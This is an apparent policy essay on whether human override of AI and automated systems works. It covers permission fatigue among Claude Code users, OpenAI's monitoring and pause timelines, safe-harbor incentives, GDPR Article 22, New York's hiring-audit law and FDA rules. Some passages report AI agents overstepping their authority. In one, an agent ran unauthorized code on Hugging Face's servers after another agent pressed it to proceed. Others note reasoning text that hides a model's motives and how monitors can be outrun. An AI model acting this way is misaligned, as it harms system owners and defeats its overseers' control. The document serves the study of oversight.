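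Refusing was easy in this test. The agent waited for an answer and refusing took one click, so testers had no deadline and little reason to fear the consequences of stopping. Nearly all the failures must therefore have come from not reading the command or not recognizing the danger. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results in an announcement promoting an alternative to permission requests, which gave it a reason to emphasize how badly people did.

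The alternative, called auto mode, uses another AI model to check each action and block risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, though it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the computer systems that a business depends on. That advice may be reasonable if there are only a few such changes, since users seem to think harder about an occasional plan than about each command in a long series.

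Many users had already stopped reading requests before the change. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let practically any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An inspector who tried a fresh copy of the program would have seen it ask for permission each time, and would not have found out how often users bypassed those requests.

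*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* shows that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt more often. According to Blockchain News's report on the study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. It also reports that interruptions rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

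In Baum and Laux's terms, these users replaced a gate with a switch. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have given the agent harder tasks, on which more went wrong. A count of interruptions can't settle this because it doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, so a user who came back only when the agent stopped could have a lot to check.

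AI agents do take actions that a human overseer would need to catch. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that, across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them 19.2 percent of the time. The tests don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make such problems worse over time. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Most of these are routine, so people start judging them quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to careful thinking when something unusual appears. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as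 an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine becomes able to do more.

Their paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the 39 percent of plans that users reject. Experienced programmers sometimes trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, so they check the plan instead of the actions. Reading the plan carefully offers little protection if the agent then departs from it.

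The argument fits the drop in vigilance that Anthropic found within single sessions. But that drop happened over dozens of requests, and it doesn't show that people lose skills over months or years. For evidence of that longer-term loss, Mitchell and her colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of automation and on early research into AI use, some of it about tasks very different from oversight, such as essay writing. They recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, better displays, rotating overseers and practice to maintain skills. Anthropic instead asked people to make fewer decisions. The two approaches can work together, because a person who no longer has to approve hundreds of harmless commands has more attention for the few that matter.

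Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should also be able to see how well AI developers oversee the agents they use internally. Outside evaluators would verify the developers' safety practices and monitor figures on this oversight.

### Whether people can act before the harm does

An override can prevent harm only if people are faster than the harm:

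time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to work < time until serious harm

In the benefits office, even a caseworker who pressed pause first thing on Tuesday would have been too late for the first families. Delaying the cut-offs would be easier than having someone watch the screen all night. The office could prepare them overnight and carry them out the next afternoon. Baum and Laux note that a review can be slow and still correct a decision, as long as it comes before the decision takes effect.

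Some systems can't wait for a person to decide. Pilots and drivers may have only seconds to take over, and automatic emergency braking leaves no time, so people have to set its limits beforehand. The benefits office could also set limits, such as no more than thirty cut-offs a night without approval. This would not catch the payroll error, but it would reduce the harm while someone worked out what had happened.

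OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives unusually specific response times. They are part of a new procedure that covers tool use by the company's more capable models during training and testing, and all tool use by its Astra models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes of its monitoring software flagging worrying activity. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff, who then have another thirty minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

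So an hour could pass between the first flag and the decision to pause, even when everyone meets these targets. Goryachev, an AI governance consultant, points out that the time to verify an alert differs from the time to stop an agent, and that OpenAI has not published a figure for the whole process.

An hour would probably have been fast enough to prevent at least the July break-in at Hugging Face, if the estimate of more than a day's warning is right. The long delay came before the security alert that led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. That alert came on July 19, 54 days after agents first reached the internet on May 26 and eight days after they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Under the sample rule, OpenAI could have claimed the presumption throughout those weeks, because its staff could interrupt the tests.

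Other harms could happen too quickly for the new procedure to stop. During the incident, one agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A thirty-minute check that began when the first agent paused would have ended far too late to prevent that step. The thirty minutes also start only when the monitoring notices something. OpenAI's monitoring examines the models' actions and internal activity, but it also relies partly on what they write as they reason, which research has found to be an unreliable guide to their motives (Fortune, 2026).

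One important strength of the procedure is that staff who are still unsure after thirty minutes are supposed to pause the training run, even without proof of danger. This makes it easier for an engineer to stop an expensive run, because they don't have to decide whether the doubt justifies the cost. But a person must still carry out the pause, and the published description doesn't indicate that the run stops by itself if nobody answers the page.

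OpenAI eventually wants to automate this step. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress about the plan in September. One of them, Representative Casar, was not satisfied with its answers, and his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) criticizes the company for not releasing the logs of the July incident. Without the logs, Congress has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of when its staff noticed each problem and how they responded.

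Automatic shutdown would remove the wait for a human decision, but it would also halt some harmless work. OpenAI's monitoring already uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and every false alarm would add to the cost. If false alarms were frequent, engineers might raise the threshold for a shutdown or exempt their own projects, much as many Claude Code users switched off permission requests.

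## How a presumption changes what developers build

A working override costs much more than adding a button. The software firm that supplies the benefits office would have to design a screen that shows when something is wrong, test it with caseworkers, and help the office train new staff. A presumption of compliance can change whether the firm pays for this work, because that decision depends partly on what the law gives the firm in return.

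### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Economists have studied a similar problem in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing skills, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers might also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to the state test to improve her performance rating.

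In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer sees only imperfect signs of what a worker does, and the worker divides limited attention among several tasks. Rewarding one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it. Sometimes a fixed wage is best for the employer, even when one task can be measured well.

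A lawmaker who wants working overrides is in a similar position to the employer, since a button is easier to check than the caseworkers' skill. The comparison isn't exact because, although the button and training compete for money, the button also makes training more valuable. But under the sample rule, the firm earns its full reward with the button alone.

As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. The worker with measurable tasks can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything. A lawmaker could try this by rewarding the provider for the button and leaving the deployer fully liable for training and staffing. But the two jobs overlap. The benefits office can't train caseworkers to spot an error that the firm's screen never shows, so the firm would also need a reason to design a better screen.

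### A choice between two overrides

An example with invented figures shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the firm cares only about its total expected cost and can build either of two overrides. A nominal override is just a pause button and costs $100,000. An effective override costs $1 million and includes a display that flags unusual nights, training and regular drills. If a court finds the firm liable, the firm pays a sanction of $3 million. The chance of liability is 50% with the nominal override and 5% with the effective one. The total expected cost is the price of the override plus the chance of liability times the sanction.

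| Legal setting | Nominal override | Effective override | What the firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 1 + 15 = 16 | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 | Effective |
| Conclusive presumption | 1 | 10 | Nominal |
| Presumption that claimants defeat half the time | 1 + 7.5 = 8.5 | 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 | Nominal |
| Presumption that claimants defeat 80 percent of the time | 1 + 12 = 13 | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 | Effective |

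Without a presumption, the effective override costs 9 more to build but saves 13.5 in expected sanctions, so it is cheaper overall. A conclusive presumption removes the sanction for both designs, so the firm saves 9 by building the worse one. Raising the sanction would not help, because a firm whose system has an override button would never pay it.

The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on how often claimants defeat it. Let *r* be the chance that a claimant who would otherwise have won can also rebut the presumption. The effective override then saves 13.5 × *r* in expected sanctions, and the firm builds it only if this is more than the extra cost of 9:

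13.5 × *r* > 9, so *r* > 2/3

In this example, the firm builds the same thing under a presumption that claimants defeat half the time as it would under a conclusive one, even though the first may look like a fair compromise. The threshold falls if effective overrides become cheaper. If a shared training program cut the cost from 10 to 6, the firm would build an effective override whenever *r* was above about 0.37.

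The wording of the law strongly affects *r*. Under the default rule in American federal courts, which changes little for most claimants, *r* could be close to one. A rule that limits what counts as a rebuttal, as the mortgage rule does for high-interest loans, could make it much lower. Access to evidence also affects *r*. To show that the pause button was useless, the mother who lost her benefits would need to know what the caseworkers' screens displayed and how the office had trained the caseworkers, but the firm and the office hold those records.

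### Why companies aim for the edge

The sample rule raises an old question about how precise laws should be. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the important difference is timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule has to be worked out only once, whereas under a standard every company has to predict what a court will require. A rule therefore tends to take less total effort when many companies face the same situation, but it can cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct.

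*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) explains that precision is a separate matter. A rule can be simple or detailed. The sample rule is very simple, but lawmakers could write an equally clear one that also covered displays, training and response times. That rule would take more work to write and follow, but fewer systems with useless overrides would be presumed compliant.

A safe harbor is usually a specific rule inside a standard, meaning a general duty that stays vague. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) contrasts it with a "sure shipwreck", which marks some conduct as definitely illegal. The two create different incentives. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) gives Morse's example of lobbyists who know that nobody will question them if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official. They tend to spend exactly $10,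 because spending more would risk trouble and the limit makes $10 seem normal to people who might have spent less.

An override rule could move companies toward the minimum it requires in the same way. Companies that would have built no override would add a button, and companies that would have built an effective one would save money by adding only a button. A sure shipwreck, here a rule that a system no human can stop always breaches the safety duties, would only move companies up to the minimum. They would have to add a button but would get no protection for having one. In the worked example, the nominal override would still cost 16 in total and the effective one 11.5, so the firm would still build the effective one. The EU's duty to provide a stop button or similar procedure works in much the same way.

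Morse noticed in tax practice that clients strained to fit inside safe harbors even when the law did not require it, for instance by changing the terms of a merger. Public bodies do this too. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that having no more than 8.5 percent of their students in special education would not raise an audit flag. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7 percent to 8.6 percent, almost exactly the threshold, though the figures alone don't show how much of the fall the threshold caused. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

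A safe harbor also lets people qualify in the easiest way. In the 1990s, the US Department of Education offered to treat a college's sports program as nondiscriminatory if women's share of its athletes was close to their share of its students. The policy encouraged colleges to add women's teams, but some instead cut men's wrestling and gymnastics, which brought in little money and had few powerful supporters.

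Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, calls safe harbors "invaluable administrative tools" but warns that they can harm people outside them. This is especially likely when the safe harbor is applied by an intermediary, who may want to save money on checks or avoid any risk. Suppose a rival firm sells benefits software that has no pause button but holds every cut-off for ten days so that families can object. This software might well be safer, but a cautious purchasing manager could still reject it because it falls outside the sample rule, even though the rule doesn't make it illegal.

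### When a safe harbor leads to better overrides

The worked example assumed that courts can usually tell an effective override from a nominal one. If they can't, a safe harbor may improve what companies build. Suppose the law is so vague that a firm faces a 0.4 chance of liability with an effective override and a 0.5 chance with a nominal one. Including expected sanctions, the nominal override costs 1 + 15 = 16 and the effective one costs 10 + 12 = 22. The firm builds the nominal one even without a presumption, because spending nine more units would reduce expected sanctions by only three.

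Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, explain why vagueness can have this effect, and also why it can have the opposite one. They consider a railroad whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields and which doesn't know how many sparks a court will tolerate. The railroad may escape liability even if it is careless, which weakens its reason to take care. But a little more care also makes it likelier to escape paying for the fires that still happen, which strengthens that reason. At the level of risk that is best for society, the railroad's gain from adding slightly more risk is:

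(1 − *F*) × *L′* − *F′* × *L*

Here *F* is the chance that a court finds the railroad liable, *L* is the expected damage, and *F′* and *L′* are how fast each rises as the railroad takes more risk. The railroad takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative. When the law is so vague that a court's verdict hardly depends on how careful the railroad was, *F′* is small and the railroad will tend to be careless. The benefits firm is in roughly this position when an effective override lowers its chance of liability only from 0.5 to 0.4.

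The firm in the example could also overcomply. Suppose it could spend another 4 on consultants' reports that prevent no harm but impress courts enough to bring the chance of liability back down to 0.05. Its total cost would be 14 + 1.5 = 15.5, slightly less than the 16 it would face with the nominal override. The firm would build the effective override and waste 4 on the reports.

A lawmaker could try to fix the problem with a larger sanction, but it would have to be more than 90, three times the original. Even a firm with an effective override would then expect to pay over 36 in sanctions. A safe harbor for firms that pass a test could be much cheaper. If the test costs 2 and protects whoever passes it, the effective override costs 10 + 2 = 12, less than the nominal override's 16, assuming that a nominal override can't pass.

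Real tests make mistakes, but in this example the test can be far from perfect and still change what the firm builds, as long as it tells effective overrides from nominal ones better than the courts do. If a nominal override had more than a 40 percent chance of passing, the firm's cheapest choice would be to build one and pay for the test. If the test wrongly failed more than a third of effective overrides, firms would give up on building them, even if no nominal override ever passed.

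The lawmaker can also make the test somewhat demanding, since the firm in the example would accept any test that cost less than 6. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, give a general reason why companies might agree to this. Uncertainty raises the chance that a regulator will object to a company's efforts, and the company gains nothing when those efforts far exceed the requirements. Large companies are therefore sometimes willing to accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. A lawmaker who offers certainty in return for just a button is asking for less than companies would have accepted.

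However, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* also finds that companies can benefit from vaguer law when they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. So where a regulator must approve an AI system before anyone uses it, the need for certainty is a weaker argument for a safe harbor.

### What the figures leave out

The example gives the firm only two choices, but without a presumption, some developers would build no override at all. Suppose a small developer would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than 6, and its chance of liability with no override is 0.6. Its expected cost would be 3.6 with no override, 4 with a nominal one and 10.3 with an effective one, so it would not build one. Under a conclusive presumption, a nominal override would reduce its expected cost to 1, so it would add one.

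The sample rule's net effect then depends on the mix of developers. If the chance of liability roughly matches the chance of harm, each small developer that adds a button lowers the chance of harm from 0.6 to 0.5, while each larger firm that gives up an effective override raises it from 0.05 to 0.5. The rule would break even with between four and five such small developers for every such firm, or fewer if a plain button prevented more harm than these figures assume. In the incidents Perez collected, people often had no technical means of stopping the system, which suggests that developers without overrides are common.

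A "sure shipwreck", a rule that makes specified conduct always illegal, could achieve the same gain as the presumption without the loss. If building a system without an override always broke the law, and the regulator caught more than two-thirds of offenders, the small developer would add an override button to avoid the sanction, and the larger firm would keep its effective override. However, the regulator would have to look for systems without a button, whereas a presumption gives developers a reason to come forward and show theirs.

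Reputation may also matter more than the law. Suppose failures happen with the same probabilities as liability, and each one loses the firm more than 20 in future sales, on top of any sanction. The firm would then build the effective override even under a conclusive presumption. A company selling to hundreds of benefits offices might fear such a loss, but a company might not if its customers can't easily switch or never hear about failures.

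Insurance can give a firm another reason to build a good override if the insurer inspects overrides and charges less for good ones. If the insurer charges every firm the same, insurance weakens that incentive, because the insurer pays when things go wrong. And if a conclusive presumption blocks most legal claims, a liability insurer has little reason to inspect overrides.

Customers could insist on effective overrides, but they would have to know which ones work. The benefits office sees a list of cut-offs each morning, and on an ordinary day the list looks the same whether or not anyone can catch an error.

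### Paying for failure as proof of oversight

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which a company sells AI-produced work and keeps skilled people in reserve to rescue the work when the AI fails. Customers can't see this reserve in the finished product. The company can show that it assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers such procedures "a poor proxy" for the ability to override. As evidence, Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a knee injury from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

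Bauer argues that a company can prove its ability only by promising to pay if the work fails. The promise costs a company much less if its staff catch most failures. Suppose a conclusive presumption protects the firm in the worked example from legal sanctions, but the firm promises to pay the benefits office 30 if the system fails. On average, the promise costs the firm 1.5 with an effective override and 15 with a nominal one. If the office will pay between 10.5 and 15 extra for a contract with the promise, the firm profits from building the effective override and making the promise, but would lose money by making the promise with a nominal one.

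In Bauer's model, such a promise must be large enough to compensate customers who can't always prove a failure, the company must have enough money or insurance to keep it, and courts must be willing to enforce it. If a customer can prove a failure 80 percent of the time, a loss of $100,000 calls for a promise of $125,000. Proof becomes harder when the same underlying AI model produces the work and checks it, since it may miss its own errors.

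The model is mainly about enforcement. Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual payment that looks like a penalty. Since a 2015 decision of the UK Supreme Court, English courts have asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the recipient. Bauer supposes that keeping skilled people in reserve could count as such an interest. But companies keep these people only if customers pay for them, and customers pay only if they trust that courts will enforce the promise.

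Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. With Bauer's figures for England, if the market expects courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the actual loss, the expected amount rises to four times the loss and companies maintain real oversight. If it expects less, the amount falls to the loss itself and the promises no longer prove anything. A shortage of insurance can cause the same collapse. In one simulation, losing cover for one period does no permanent damage, but losing it for three causes the collapse, and restoring cover afterwards does not bring the promises back.

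A computer has checked the core of Bauer's proofs, so the doubts are about the assumptions. Bauer takes the figures from legal sources rather than estimating them from contract data, and knows of no court that has yet recognized human oversight as a legitimate interest of this kind. Bauer also declares a business interest, as founder and managing director of the compliance advisory firm Aegis Compliance and Strategies and as author and publisher of a practitioner's book that draws on the research. The firm might gain clients if companies started making such promises.

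The model covers promises in contracts, not presumptions in statutes. A presumption of compliance would not cancel a promise the software firm made to the benefits office, but it could leave the office with little reason to ask for one. Most of the harm from a wrongful cut-off falls on the families. If the sample rule also protects the office against their claims, the office is unlikely to pay 10.5 extra for a promise about losses it does not bear.

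Bauer's claim that only a promise to pay can certify oversight also seems too strong. Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in the Claude Code study, test oversight directly. But a test measures only the staff present that day, and their skill may fade. A promise to pay gives the company a reason to maintain that skill while the contract lasts.

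## Human review as a way out of automated-decision rules

Several laws exempt organizations from some duties if a person reviews a computer's output before a decision is made. Two of them, Europe's data protection law and a New York City hiring law, have been in force long enough to show how companies respond. A third exempts some medical software from US device regulation if a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations.

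### Adding a person to an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this is a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A company can still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

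Article 22 also doesn't apply if software only recommends a decision and an employee makes it, because the article covers only "solely" automated decisions. The benefits office could ask a caseworker to confirm every cut-off and argue that its decisions were no longer solely automated. The rest of the GDPR would still apply, including the duty to keep personal data accurate.

European data protection authorities foresaw that human review could be used to avoid the rules on automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, that the authorities' guidelines require the human's part to be more than symbolic and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines leave open how a court should tell a symbolic review from a real one.

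The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that problem in April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said its internal protocols required them to analyze facts besides the software's output.

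According to the law firm De Clercq, the lower court had accepted Uber's review process as "meaningful human intervention" based on Uber's explanation, including the requirement that both employees agree. The appeal court asked what the employees had actually done. Uber said that its team in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but could not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the judgment, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and then decided whether to make the deactivation permanent.

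Three of the four drivers won on this point. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, so the court found it plausible enough that a human was really involved. Fountain Court (2023) presents the rulings as a rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop". Fountain Court is the London barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' counsel.

The two courts disagreed about the same procedure because they required different evidence. The lower court accepted a description of the review, while the appeal court expected Uber to show how the employees had influenced the result. Under the sample rule, the description would probably be enough for Uber to be presumed compliant. The drivers would then have to prove that two people in Kraków had not really thought about their cases, even though only Uber had the records to settle that.

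The fourth driver's case also suggests that a company could easily respond to the judgment by adding a ten-minute call to every deactivation while still following the software each time. An interview proves that a human was involved, but not that anything the driver said could have changed the outcome.

Both companies also had to tell drivers more about how the software worked. The court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything, and it required the companies to explain the factors behind a decision and their relative weight. Uber was slow to comply, and a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023, according to the EU agency Eurofound. But the appeal court held that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection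 authority took a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch interpretation, an organization that adds a genuine reviewer no longer owes the person an explanation of the software, even if the reviewer relied on it heavily.

Leaving people out entirely can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations from 2018 to 2022, some for suspected fraud and some for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that received the original complaint, reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported that Uber would appeal and denied ever automating permanent deactivations.

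Uber also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If that is right, one employee could have spent a careful hour reviewing each case and finished in less than a month. Real review is feasible when decisions are rare and serious. It is much harder for the temporary fraud suspensions, which Uber described as usually brief. A collective claim in the Netherlands, in a document published by the Dutch judiciary, Rechtspraak, alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its system sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. Human review of those decisions is practically impossible, because it would have to happen for every ride before the passenger gave up waiting.

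### When a score is already the decision

A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one organization runs the algorithm and another makes the decision. The *OQ* case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held about her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

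In December 2023 the CJEU held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a consumer's credit score, the calculation is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 of the GDPR even though its score had largely determined the outcome. The loan applicant would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court called this a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection.

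This approach makes it harder to avoid the rules by pointing to a human who could theoretically say no. Someone at the bank may have had the power to approve the loan despite the score, but that power rarely affected the outcome. If the benefits office bought fraud scores from an outside agency and its caseworkers nearly always cut off people with high scores, the outside agency might be making automated decisions in the same way.

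A score that determines the outcome in almost every case counts as an automated decision, but the court did not decide whether one that determines 70 percent of outcomes would. The court's test concerns how strongly the score influences the bank's decisions, not how carefully the bank checks the score.

### Changes in the EU and UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. This package is separate from the AI Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position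 on October 21. Negotiations over the final law come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions, provided that the organization tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

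The UK's reform may weaken protection for people who would rather have a human decide. But it also gives companies less reason to pay someone just to click "approve" when they can lawfully automate the decision. The people affected then know that a computer decided, so they can ask for a human when one is most likely to help.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for differences in how it treats candidates by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

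The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the three ways a tool can qualify:

- The employer relies on its output alone.
- The employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a human.

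An employer can therefore stay outside the law while using the software on every candidate. Suppose a company gives 40 percent of the weight to a software score, 40 percent to an interview and 20 percent to experience. The score doesn't count for more than the interview, so the law requires no audit or notice. If the company moves one percentage point from the interview to the score, the law applies. Outsiders can't see these weights, and managers might not follow them.

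*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did in the law's first months. The researchers started with 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, added some others, removed those with no likely connection to New York, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and job listings as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

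A search of 391 employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the employers had no openings in the city at the time, but the figures were similarly low among the 267 that did, with 14 audits and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. A year later, Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 public audit reports under the law.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95 percent of employers broke the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because nobody can draw that conclusion. An employer with no published audit might:

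- not use such a tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but keep the results private to reduce its legal risk;
- send its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have published the documents where applicants are unlikely to find them.

Some of these explanations are lawful, some are breaches, and the third could be either. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen any notice sent only after submission. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers.

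The employers' replies suggest that the third explanation was common. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One other employer had stopped using its software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Some companies assured applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on software, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers tools that are given the most weight in a decision.

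The published audits were also suspiciously favorable. They usually reported impact ratios, which divide a tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the group it selects most often. US authorities often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed many tools on the market fell short, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

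Employers had a good financial reason not to publish an audit. The highest fine for a missing audit is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a bad published result could help rejected candidates bring a much larger discrimination claim. The definition made not publishing even safer, because an employer could explain the missing audit by saying that humans made its decisions.

The city did little to test such explanations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department otherwise depended on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 percent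 of their test calls never reached the department.

Reviewing published audits could not have revealed which employers had wrongly decided that the law didn't apply to them, because those employers had published no audits. The department has agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. A demonstration would show what the tool recommends, but the department would have to compare scores with hiring decisions to learn whether managers treat a score as one factor among several.

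California's tests for human involvement are stricter than New York's because the reviewer must analyze the output and other relevant information. New York's definition depends only on how much weight the output gets, so an employer can fall outside the rules even if its interviewer is careless.

### Software whose reasoning a clinician can check

US law exempts some medical software on a different ground. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, so its maker doesn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, such as heart recordings. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional or give them recommendations. Finally, the professional must be able to review the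 basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug. If it displays the patient's kidney test result and the published guideline that calls for the reduction, the doctor can check both and disagree. If it displays only the dose, the doctor can still reject it but has no basis for doing so. The power to reject the dose would be enough under the sample rule, but the exemption also requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for the recommendation. A program can qualify even if most of its users never look at the explanation, because the exemption doesn't require them to.

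The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, interpreted the exemption narrowly. The agency expected developers to explain in plain language what data the software used, how its logic worked and how well it had performed in validation studies. It also warned about automation bias. Software for urgent decisions did not qualify, because a clinician in an emergency may have no time to check the reasoning. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options did not qualify either.

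In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and relaxed the last restriction. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. This is sensible in one respect, since adding bad options to a list would not make a doctor think harder. But a single answer is easy to accept without thinking, so the exemption now relies more on clinicians being able and willing to review the reasoning.

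General-purpose language models fit this scheme poorly, because the same model can suggest options in one conversation and issue an urgent instruction in the next. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 on clinical scenarios, with instructions to stay within the FDA's limits. Both could still be led to give advice specific enough to make software a device, particularly in emergencies. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a developer can't ensure that a product stays exempt just by instructing the model to behave like exempt software.

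A language model can also produce a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can usefully check the facts and guidelines it cites, but this doesn't reveal why the model left something out.

### How reviewers behave

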